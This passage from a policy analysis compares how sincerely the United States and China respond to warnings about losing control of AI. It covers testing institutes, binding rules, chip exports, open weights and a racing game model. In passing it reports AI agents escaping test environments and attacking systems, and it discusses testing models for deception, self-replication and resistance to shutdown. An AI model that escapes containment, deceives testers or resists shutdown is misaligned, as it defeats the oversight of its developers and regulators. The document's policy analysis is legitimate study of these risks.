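| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's (July 2026) | None dedicated to it (October 2025) |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers, since 2024 | No testing role; members run their own tests (2025) |
| Power to delay a release | None (July 2026) | None (October 2025) |
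| Published work on loss of control | Short pieces on cheating and misdirected agents (2025–26); no model assessments since June 2026 | Call for warning thresholds (February 2025); a member's tests for deception and self-replication (July 2025) |
| Main audience | American developers and agencies | Foreign governments and institutes |

Spending is harder to compare because CnAISDA had no budget to compare with CAISI's, and the Chinese institutions that test models also do much other work. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts China's core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. That figure measures business activity, though it is sometimes mistaken for public spending. A closer equivalent to the American figures is a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) that state-backed investors set up for the AI industry in January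 2025, though investors hope to get their money back.

| | Safety research and testing | AI capability and use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $55 million for all NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI (fiscal 2026, enacted) | $5 billion for AI in science (pledged July 2026); $46 billion for Pentagon AI infrastructure (fiscal 2027, requested) |
| China | Nothing of its own for CnAISDA (October 2025); no comparable total for its members | About 60 billion yuan in a state-backed investment fund (January 2025) |

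### What does an institute prove?

A small advisory body fits all three readings. Worried officials might start with one because they need to learn how to test AI before they can regulate it. A government that wanted only influence would open one to join the meetings of countries that already had one. Officials who believed the warnings but put growth first would like one because they wouldn't have to follow its advice.

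To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks these three kinds of government are equally likely, and that 30% of the first kind would create only a small advisory body, compared with 80% of each of the other two. If the observer then finds that a government has created only such a body, they should lower the chance that it puts control first from 33% to 16%. The chance that it believes its warnings, whether or not it puts control first, would fall much less, from 67% to 58%, so weak institutes, like missing restraints, are mainly evidence about priorities.

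An institute with money and authority over domestic developers would be the best evidence of sincere concern, but neither country has one. America's CAISI tests American models at home, which earns the US little credit abroad, and the administration has asked for more money for it while cutting neighbouring programmes. That is hard to explain as positioning, even though the official reasons for the money emphasise American dominance. It fits a government that wants to know what its companies' models can do without being obliged to act on the results. China's CnAISDA, as it stood in 2025, is the part of China's record on loss of control that best fits positioning, although the people running it seem to mean what they say. The Shanghai laboratory's tests are better evidence of Chinese concern because they took more work than sending a delegation and setting up a website.

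The main weakness in both countries is that neither CAISI nor the Shanghai laboratory has the right to hold back a dangerous model, and more money would not fix that. Letting them delay a release for a month would add almost nothing to their budgets. The delay would mostly hurt the developer, such as OpenAI or Moonshot, and whichever government was counting on the model to come out first.

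## Which binding rules address loss of control?

Neither country's testers can block the release of a dangerous model, but a regulator could if the law allowed it. As of early December 2026, no national law in China or the United States required a developer to show that it could control a model before releasing it. China came closer because its companies need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public, but that clearance depends mostly on the content of the chatbot's answers.

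A rule is strong evidence of concern if it names loss of control, applies during training or before release, lets someone halt a system, and carries a penalty that officials have imposed. Some Chinese documents that sound like rules don't bind companies. Laws from the legislature and "measures" from ministries are binding, but "opinions" and "guidelines" mostly set goals for officials. National standards bind companies only if they are mandatory, and most are only recommended.

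### China's filing system

The strongest Chinese rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. An official could stretch "reliable" to cover a model that resists its operators, but none of these requirements was written to address such a model.

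The filing system gives officials real power over companies. Article 21 also lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service. In 2023, Chinese firms trying to catch up with ChatGPT delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the measures, according to Outlook India. Beijing was therefore willing to make its own companies wait, at least to control content.

China's rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and open-source releases, according to AI Safety in China's summary of an article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including a DeepSeek employee. A laboratory could therefore train a model that deceives its testers, and use it internally, without filing anything. The rules also wouldn't cover an escape during testing, like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

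Regulators could have used the system to look for such models. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) pointed out that developers already assess their own models when they register, so officials could add extreme risks to the assessment. In February 2024, TC260 had advised providers to watch for deception, self-copying and self-modification, though it set no concrete tests for them. But the committee left those long-term risks out when it published a first draft of the same document as a national standard in May. The final standard's 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. TC260 did include self-copying in its September 2024 framework, but that framework is voluntary.

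Chinese enforcement is patchy. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes a 2025 Concordia AI report that calls it "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have punished a developer because its model escaped control.

Most of China's other binding AI rules are about information or particular products. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. A regulation on AI companions, in force since July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors. Its draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts, but the final text requires only "necessary intervention measures", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

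In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that apply earlier than the other rules but get less attention. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures cover research that the filing system misses, and the ministry dropped a clause in the draft that would have required committees only "where conditions permit". But a developer's own committee can do the first review, and official institutes are still planning the standards that reviewers will use. Whether reviewers check that people could stop the finished model will depend partly on those standards.

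The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks higher than any of these measures but requires less of companies. In October 2025 the legislature added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new duties.

### What the agent policy requires

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued the policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Its Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions", and the official English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls it "guidelines", though press reports often call it rules. Its stated purpose is to carry out the AI Plus campaign. In the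 CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says the campaign aims for an adoption rate above 70% for agents and similar products by 2027.

The same official, discussing assistants on phones and agents in the cloud, named "behavioural loss of control" (*xingwei shikong*, 行为失控) as a danger, alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. An assistant that deleted its owner's files without asking would be out of control in this sense, but the owner could still switch it off.

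The Straits Times reported a duty on developers to get better at stopping improper behaviour, but a translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, words it more softly. In that version, it appears in a passage on improving the industry's "toolchains", under the heading "Consolidating the Foundation for Development". The passage describes tools that China wants to develop and sets no deadline or minimum standard, so a company would find it hard to break the rule. The policy also calls for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, which is closer to a safeguard.

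City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk fields will be subject to mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields regulate themselves. Recalls are the closest the policy comes to a power to halt a system. But the policy sorts agents by where people use them. It names healthcare, transport, media and public security for mandatory standards, and a coding agent that helps an AI laboratory build its next model belongs to none of these fields.

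### A standard, a law and an emergency plan

The most promising Chinese rule is a planned mandatory national standard for AI agents. By late July 2026 the authorities had approved a project to write it, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Standard-setters have also published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools.

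A 90-page TC260 report from earlier in the year gives some idea of what a binding text might include. The committee identified 11 threats to agents' security and proposed eight new standards. Most of the report is about near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But TC260 also proposed limits on how far an agent may act by itself, and ways for people to intervene. If those two proposals became mandatory, Chinese developers would be legally required to be able to stop their agents.

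A national AI law is further away. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. Three groups of scholars have written their own drafts. The latest, from Nanjing University, is a 13-page statement of principles that would leave most of the detail to later regulations. That April, articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single law. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the other drafts, had replied to similar doubts in two earlier essays. According to AI Safety in China, she argued that the plan was evolving rather than stalling, and that lawmakers could add AI provisions to existing laws.

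Officials have sounded more eager since Xi asked for laws to keep AI under human control. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, said in August that China was speeding up its research into legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the economic planning agency promised faster work on laws and safety standards covering models from development to use. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws but would get transition periods and room for trial and error, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report. Three days later the legislature's standing committee approved the treaty for WAICO, an international AI organisation, and passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China had not yet published a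 draft of its own AI law.

Shortly before talks planned for September 2026, China and the United States both signed the G20's Carolina Principles, which discourage laws specific to AI. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector and legislate only for "novel considerations", according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. A machine that resists shutdown is surely novel, so either government could still legislate on loss of control without contradicting the principles.

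China's emergency planners have moved faster than its legislators. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They may be right, though the same list includes data security. The plan assigns work to officials but does not limit what laboratories may build.

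TC260's more detailed guidelines of September 2025 show more clearly which emergencies officials expected. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and an example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines advise companies to hold drills, monitor models in real time, suspend a failing service and notify regulators. These measures would also help with a runaway model, but AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines. TC260 had published the second edition of its framework, which warns of AI threatening human survival, the same month.

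### Washington's lapsed duty and its voluntary accord

For fifteen months, the reporting duty in Biden's order was a binding US rule that covered training itself. Trump revoked the order, and no federal rule has replaced the duty. Bills in Congress and in Utah use the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The nearest thing to a successor is the White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A signatory that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and Trump's anger. His anger may be a serious deterrent, but he could be just as angry with a company that fell behind China.

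### What Washington did about state laws

California and New York have passed laws that address loss of control, but the federal government has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists evading the developer's control as a dangerous capability. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for reporting. Both states require developers to explain how they would deal with loss of control, but neither approves models before release.

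The Trump administration has worked to prevent more laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. None of these actions repealed California's or New York's law, because overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress.

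The clearest evidence of what the White House would not accept is a Utah bill. Proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate.

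The administration has a respectable argument against state laws. An industry group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025 alone, and a company that operates in all fifty states would understandably prefer one rulebook. This argument explains opposition to Colorado's law better than opposition to Fiefia's bill in Utah, because developers already had to publish a safety framework in California and a second one would have added little work. But Fiefia's bill also required plans to protect children from chatbots, so the White House may not have objected to the part about extreme risks.

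Congress has been less hostile to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a milder House draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and in return require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and 203 state legislators opposed the freeze.

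The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding new duties on transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. California's law already deals with risk transparency and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, though what lawmakers will do is unclear. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law in early December.

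### The rules compared

| Rule | Binds developers? | Names loss of control? | When does it apply? | Who can halt a system? | Penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | No | Before public launch | CAC and other regulators | Warning or suspension; fines under other laws | Uneven; mainly on content |
| China: Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025) | No new duties | No | Neither stage | Nobody | None | Nothing to enforce |
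| China: ethics review measures (2026) | Yes | Depends on standards still to come | Before a project starts | Ethics committees | Details still to come | Too early to judge |
| China: agent policy (May 2026) | Not by itself | Yes, in a loose sense | Mostly in use | Regulators, through planned recalls | Depends on later standards | Too early to judge |
| China: mandatory agent standard | Yes, once adopted | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet in force |
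| China: national AI law | No official draft | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet in force |
| China: emergency response plan (2025) | No; directs officials | No; lists "AI security" | During an emergency | Officials, under other laws | None of its own | No known AI case |
| US: Biden's reporting duty (2023–25) | Yes, until revoked | Yes | During training | Nobody | None for a bad result | Lapsed |
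| US: White House Accord (2026) | No | No specific duty reported | Not tied to a stage | Nobody | None | Unenforceable |
| California: SB 53 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Before release and in use | Nobody | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

### Does either pattern settle the question of sincerity?

China has more binding AI law than the United States, and its regulators can stop a product, which American officials have done only by using export-control powers. But the Party wanted the filing system to control information, and would have built it even if it had no fear of losing control of AI. The number of Chinese AI rules is therefore almost no evidence of whether the leadership has that fear.

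Regulators have not used the system to require tests for deception or self-copying, and this omission is more revealing than what they have done with it. It is stronger evidence than a missing restraint usually is, because the power has existed since 2023, companies already fill in the assessment, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already has such tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the governments that believed their warnings would have added these tests by now, compared with a tenth of those that did not. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that Beijing believes its warnings should then lower that estimate to 36%.

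That drop is noticeable but far from proof. An official who thought the danger was distant would have had no reason to add the tests in 2024, and specialists still disagree about how well the tests work. Reports of models attacking real systems reached Chinese regulators only in summer 2026, and the CAC may prefer to put new tests into the standard for agents.

American developers publish more about extreme risks than Chinese developers do. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. The *Science* article calls for Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about how they make their most advanced systems safe. But the American disclosures are not evidence of what the federal government believes. Companies started publishing such reports voluntarily, California now requires them to publish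 their frameworks, and the White House fought a similar requirement in Utah.

Trump also had a system he could have used, because developers were already supposed to report tests for self-replication when he took office. He could have kept that one duty and cancelled the rest of Biden's order. He had promised to revoke the whole order, so his decision is little evidence of whether he thought AI could escape control. It does suggest that he cared more about sparing industry even a small burden than about getting the information. The White House took the same side in Utah a year later, with less excuse because it was no longer undoing a rival's work.

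The Chinese standard for agents will be a fairer test of sincerity than anything either government has adopted. If Beijing makes every developer prove that people can shut an agent down, and blocks those that fail, the observer in the invented example should raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 83%. A standard that applied only to hospitals and phone assistants would protect many more people from everyday harm, but it would leave Moonshot free to test its next model however it liked.

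## Do policies on chips, compute and open weights fit the warnings?

A government can act against dangerous AI before a model is finished by limiting the computing power that developers train it with. It can also forbid them to publish the model's weights. A government that feared losing control of AI would probably try at least one of these on its own companies. The United States instead limits China's computing power, but in 2026 it licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. It also helped American companies build data centres faster. China warns of loss of control while developing its own chips, adding computing power and promoting models that anyone can download.

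### Who is keeping Nvidia's chips out of China?

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, to slow both its armed forces and its AI developers. In December 2025 Trump announced an exception for the H200, a Nvidia processor that is now two generations behind the company's best. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came out on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence. Under the new rule they judge each application separately, on conditions that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

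- The sale must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers for use at home.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

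These conditions protect American supply, revenue and technical leadership. None covers what the buyer trains on the chips or whether anyone could stop the finished model. American officials could have asked buyers to report any model that broke out of a test environment, though Beijing might have forbidden its companies to agree.

The official justification was commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

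By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia had not delivered any, because the buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* gives the later figures in the table.

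| Date (2026) | What the figure measures | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| May | Most that Washington would let the ten buyers have, at 75,000 each | 750,000 |
| July | Total that Beijing might approve, according to press reports | Fewer than 200,000 |
| November | Stock in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland | About 600,000 |
| November | Deliveries to several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

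Washington was therefore ready to license more than three times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly ready to let in. Prices on the unofficial market reflect the shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

Beijing's reported reasons for limiting purchases of American chips have nothing to do with fear of losing control of AI. A deliberate cap on its own developers' computing power would be some of the best possible evidence of that fear, and the numbers alone could be mistaken for one. But Chinese officials do not want to depend on American technology, and they worry that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through the United States on the way to China. They also want companies to keep scarce H200s for training and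 run their finished models on Chinese processors. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed "controllable" AI hardware and software, he meant products that foreigners could not cut off.

Beijing's limit probably slows Chinese developers, but as a side effect of building a domestic chip industry. Chinese companies are also buying computing power in other forms. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

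The licensed trade stopped in November. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the 17th that the company was no longer shipping the H200 or related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not explain why. Washington had not withdrawn the January rule, so Nvidia's decision is not evidence that the US government had changed its position.

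### Rented chips and new data centres

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Companies from other countries under American arms embargoes face the same limit.

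The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted. It formally ends Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the new rule is a licensing requirement rather than a ban, and companies have 90 days to adjust.

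The rule requires suppliers to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. A government afraid of runaway AI would want that information about every large developer, because training the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power. But an American laboratory can train the world's most capable model in Texas without reporting anything under this rule.

The administration said the rule was meant to protect national security and close a gap in its controls on shipments. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, instead attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang, who had just left Nvidia after reports linking him to a woman whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects those reports.

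China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Xi had made nearly the same complaint in July, alongside his warning about human control. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the US rule on remote access to advanced chips would disrupt supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither side discussed the rule as a way to keep AI under control.

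Trump's plans for future sales also suggest that the main aim is to stay ahead. In November he said the US might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. That delay would help preserve an American lead but would do less to prevent an AI from escaping human control, since a developer can make up for older chips by using more of them.

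Biden and Trump have both tried to increase domestic computing power. In January 2025, in his last days in office, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for large AI data centres. His order also called for evaluating the national security implications of models developed on those sites. That July, Trump replaced it with an order to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and dropped the evaluations. The evaluations would hardly have slowed construction, so dropping them is better evidence of whether policy fits the warnings than the building programme is.

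### Publishing models that nobody can recall

If a model with open weights later proved to resist correction, its maker could shut it down on its own servers but not on anyone else's. Both governments nevertheless favour publication. Trump's AI Action Plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, but calls for government support for open models, partly because they could become global standards. In 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restrictions for the time being, but asked officials to keep collecting evidence in case restrictions became necessary.

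China has gained more from openness than the United States has. Publishing weights helped its companies find users abroad even though their models trailed American ones by about seven months, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Some American companies switched to Chinese models to save money. People in the industry had already been speculating that China's openness could not last when Xi endorsed open source in Shanghai in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer gives two reasons in DigiChina's collection: companies need more revenue as training becomes more expensive, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release.

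Chinese regulators warned in September 2025, in TC260's Framework 2.0, that criminals could abuse open models. The warning concerned misuse rather than loss of control, and companies remained free to publish such models. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had got past a test environment developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

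Open weights also have some safety benefits. Outside researchers can inspect a published model, and defenders can adapt it. CNA reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A government could therefore support open models and still be sincerely worried about losing control of AI. It would be harder to explain why such a government let companies publish models without ever testing them for deception or resistance to shutdown.

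Beijing may be reconsidering. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The limits could extend to unreleased models. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

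Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment offered safety as an explanation for the Chinese talks. He said China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous", and compared its position to Washington's earlier in the year, when the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos. Rebecca Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether the talks came from real concern about alignment or from a growing preoccupation with leaks of technology and know-how.

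The reported details fit a fear of leaks better than a fear of losing control. Penalties for theft protect a company's secrets but do not make its models easier to stop. Limits on foreigners would also do little to prevent loss of control, because a careless user in Hangzhou can lose control of a model as easily as one in Berlin. Singer's comparison suggests a fear of hackers, which is a separate danger.

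However, a developer can't publish weights online for Chinese users alone. Effective limits on foreign access would probably mean keeping the best models on company servers, where their makers could withdraw them. Beijing could therefore make its models easier to control without intending to. The rule's wording would help to show Beijing's motive. A limit based on a model's nationality or commercial value would suggest fear of leaks, while one based on how the model behaved in tests of control would suggest concern about losing control.

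### Would two frightened governments race anyway?

Most of these policies look like those of governments that don't believe their own warnings. But two governments that did believe them might act much the same way if neither trusted the other to slow down.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could go wrong for the United States in three ways. China might win, the two countries might go to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that American racing could provoke it to start. Each country would then see the other's speed as a reason to hurry.

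A simple game with invented payoffs shows how this affects the evidence. Two governments each choose, at the same time, whether to race, by developing the most capable AI as fast as possible, or to restrain themselves, by accepting delays to keep AI under control. Higher numbers are better.

| Type of government | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It alone restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
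| Fears loss of control | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not fear it | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two types of government differ only in how they value racing while the rival holds back. A government that doesn't fear losing control of AI likes that outcome best, while one that does would rather both held back, because it might lose control of the AI it won with. Both types do worst if they hold back while the rival races.

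Let *p* be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that its rival will restrain itself. The fearful government compares two expected payoffs:

- Restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, so *p* must be above one half. If *p* is 60%, the government expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.2 from racing, so it holds back. If *p* is 40%, it expects 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it races. The government without the fear expects 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from racing. That is always 1 more than it expects from restraint, so it races whatever it expects its rival to do.

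When *p* is below one half, both types race, so by Bayes' rule, seeing a government race should not change anyone's mind about whether it is sincere. Even a government that races while its rival holds back may be sincere, because it had to choose before it knew what the rival would do.

Two sincere governments can stay trapped like this. Suppose both fear losing control, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other does. A government without the fear never restrains itself, so neither can put *p* above 40%. Both race and get 1, although both would have got 4 if both had held back. Watching the other race doesn't tell either government whether the other is afraid, because each expected the other to race in either case. Each still thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is sincere, and if nothing else changes they will race again next year.

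Learning that they share a fear of losing control of AI would not be enough to stop Washington and Beijing from racing. A fearful government will still race if it expects its rival to, so each needs reason to think the other will hold back. That is hard to establish with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. If Beijing announced a pause in training, American officials would have trouble checking it, and Chinese officials would have the same trouble with an American pause.

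The result depends on how strong the fear is. If a government thought racing was so dangerous that it valued racing alone at 2 and a mutual race at 0.5, it would hold back once it saw more than a 20% chance that its rival would too. So when a government races despite having some trust in its rival, outsiders can reasonably doubt that its fear is extreme, but they can't conclude that it has no fear.

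Chip controls could make restraint less risky for the country that imposes them. If they slowed the rival enough to raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, a fearful government would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would also hold back, rather than one in two, to justify restraint. This is the strongest argument for seeing America's chip controls as part of a sincere effort to keep AI under control. But it holds only if the leading country uses the time it gains to slow down, and the US government has so far used it to speed up permits for data centres.

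The game leaves out a lot. Real governments can slow down a little, change course, or make agreements, and they don't all see the danger as a race between two countries. But the game's lesson about evidence is fairly robust, because it depends only on a government being fearful and considering falling behind even worse than racing.

### Safety measures that barely slow the race

Some safety measures are still evidence of whether a government fears losing control of AI, because it can take them while racing. Suppose a measure would slow a government down, lowering its payoff by 0.1 whatever its rival did, and the extra safety was worth 0.5 to a government with that fear and nothing to one without it. The fearful government would gain 0.4 by adopting the measure, even if it didn't trust its rival. The other would lose 0.1, so it would adopt the measure only for another reason.

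Containment is a good candidate. A stronger test environment takes engineers' time but hardly delays a model's training. It also makes the model's weights harder to steal, so a government that feared only spies would want it too.

Developers can test a model for deception while they prepare to launch it. Tests become expensive when the developer has to wait for the results or fix the problems they reveal. This is one reason governments prefer tests that don't block a release.

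A developer whose model escapes could report this confidentially to its own government without helping a rival. A rule requiring such reports might help with cyber defence but would serve few other aims, so it is better evidence of concern about losing control than general rules on testing or containment. California requires some of these reports, but as of early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese national government was known to have a rule in force that specifically required them.

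As with safety budgets, we learn more when a government leaves out such easy measures than when it adopts them. It can't plausibly blame the AI race for leaving them out, so there must be another explanation, such as doubt that the tests work or a general dislike of regulation.

American officials have shown that they can test a model quickly. On 23 July 2026, within a week of the Shanghai conference at which Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the US government posted NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, so it evidently made an exception for a Chinese model. One test measured how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Publishing the result informed defenders and drew attention to the dangers of a competitor's product. A similar report on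 whether an American model resisted shutdown would have been just as easy to produce and much better evidence of concern about control.

### Choices that the race does not explain

The game may not excuse the release of open weights. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to train powerful models, but no obvious reason to let its companies give them away. When Moonshot publishes its weights, American developers can study and adapt them too. If Beijing were racing only because it distrusted Washington, it would have reason to keep its best models from being published. On this argument, allowing companies to publish powerful models goes beyond what competition requires, so it counts against the sincerity of Beijing's warnings even if racing does not.

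A defender of Beijing can reply that countries also compete for users. A developer that is slightly behind can win foreign customers by offering free models that they can adapt, and those customers may later buy Chinese chips and services. Open weights are therefore a sensible way to compete, but rivalry does not force a frightened government to allow them. Allowing them suggests that Beijing accepts some extra risk of losing control for the sake of influence and sales, as the subordination reading predicts.

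A better reply is that officials may have thought the published models were too weak to be dangerous. That view was defensible in 2025 but became less so in the summer of 2026, as reports of escapes accumulated and Chinese models approached the frontier.

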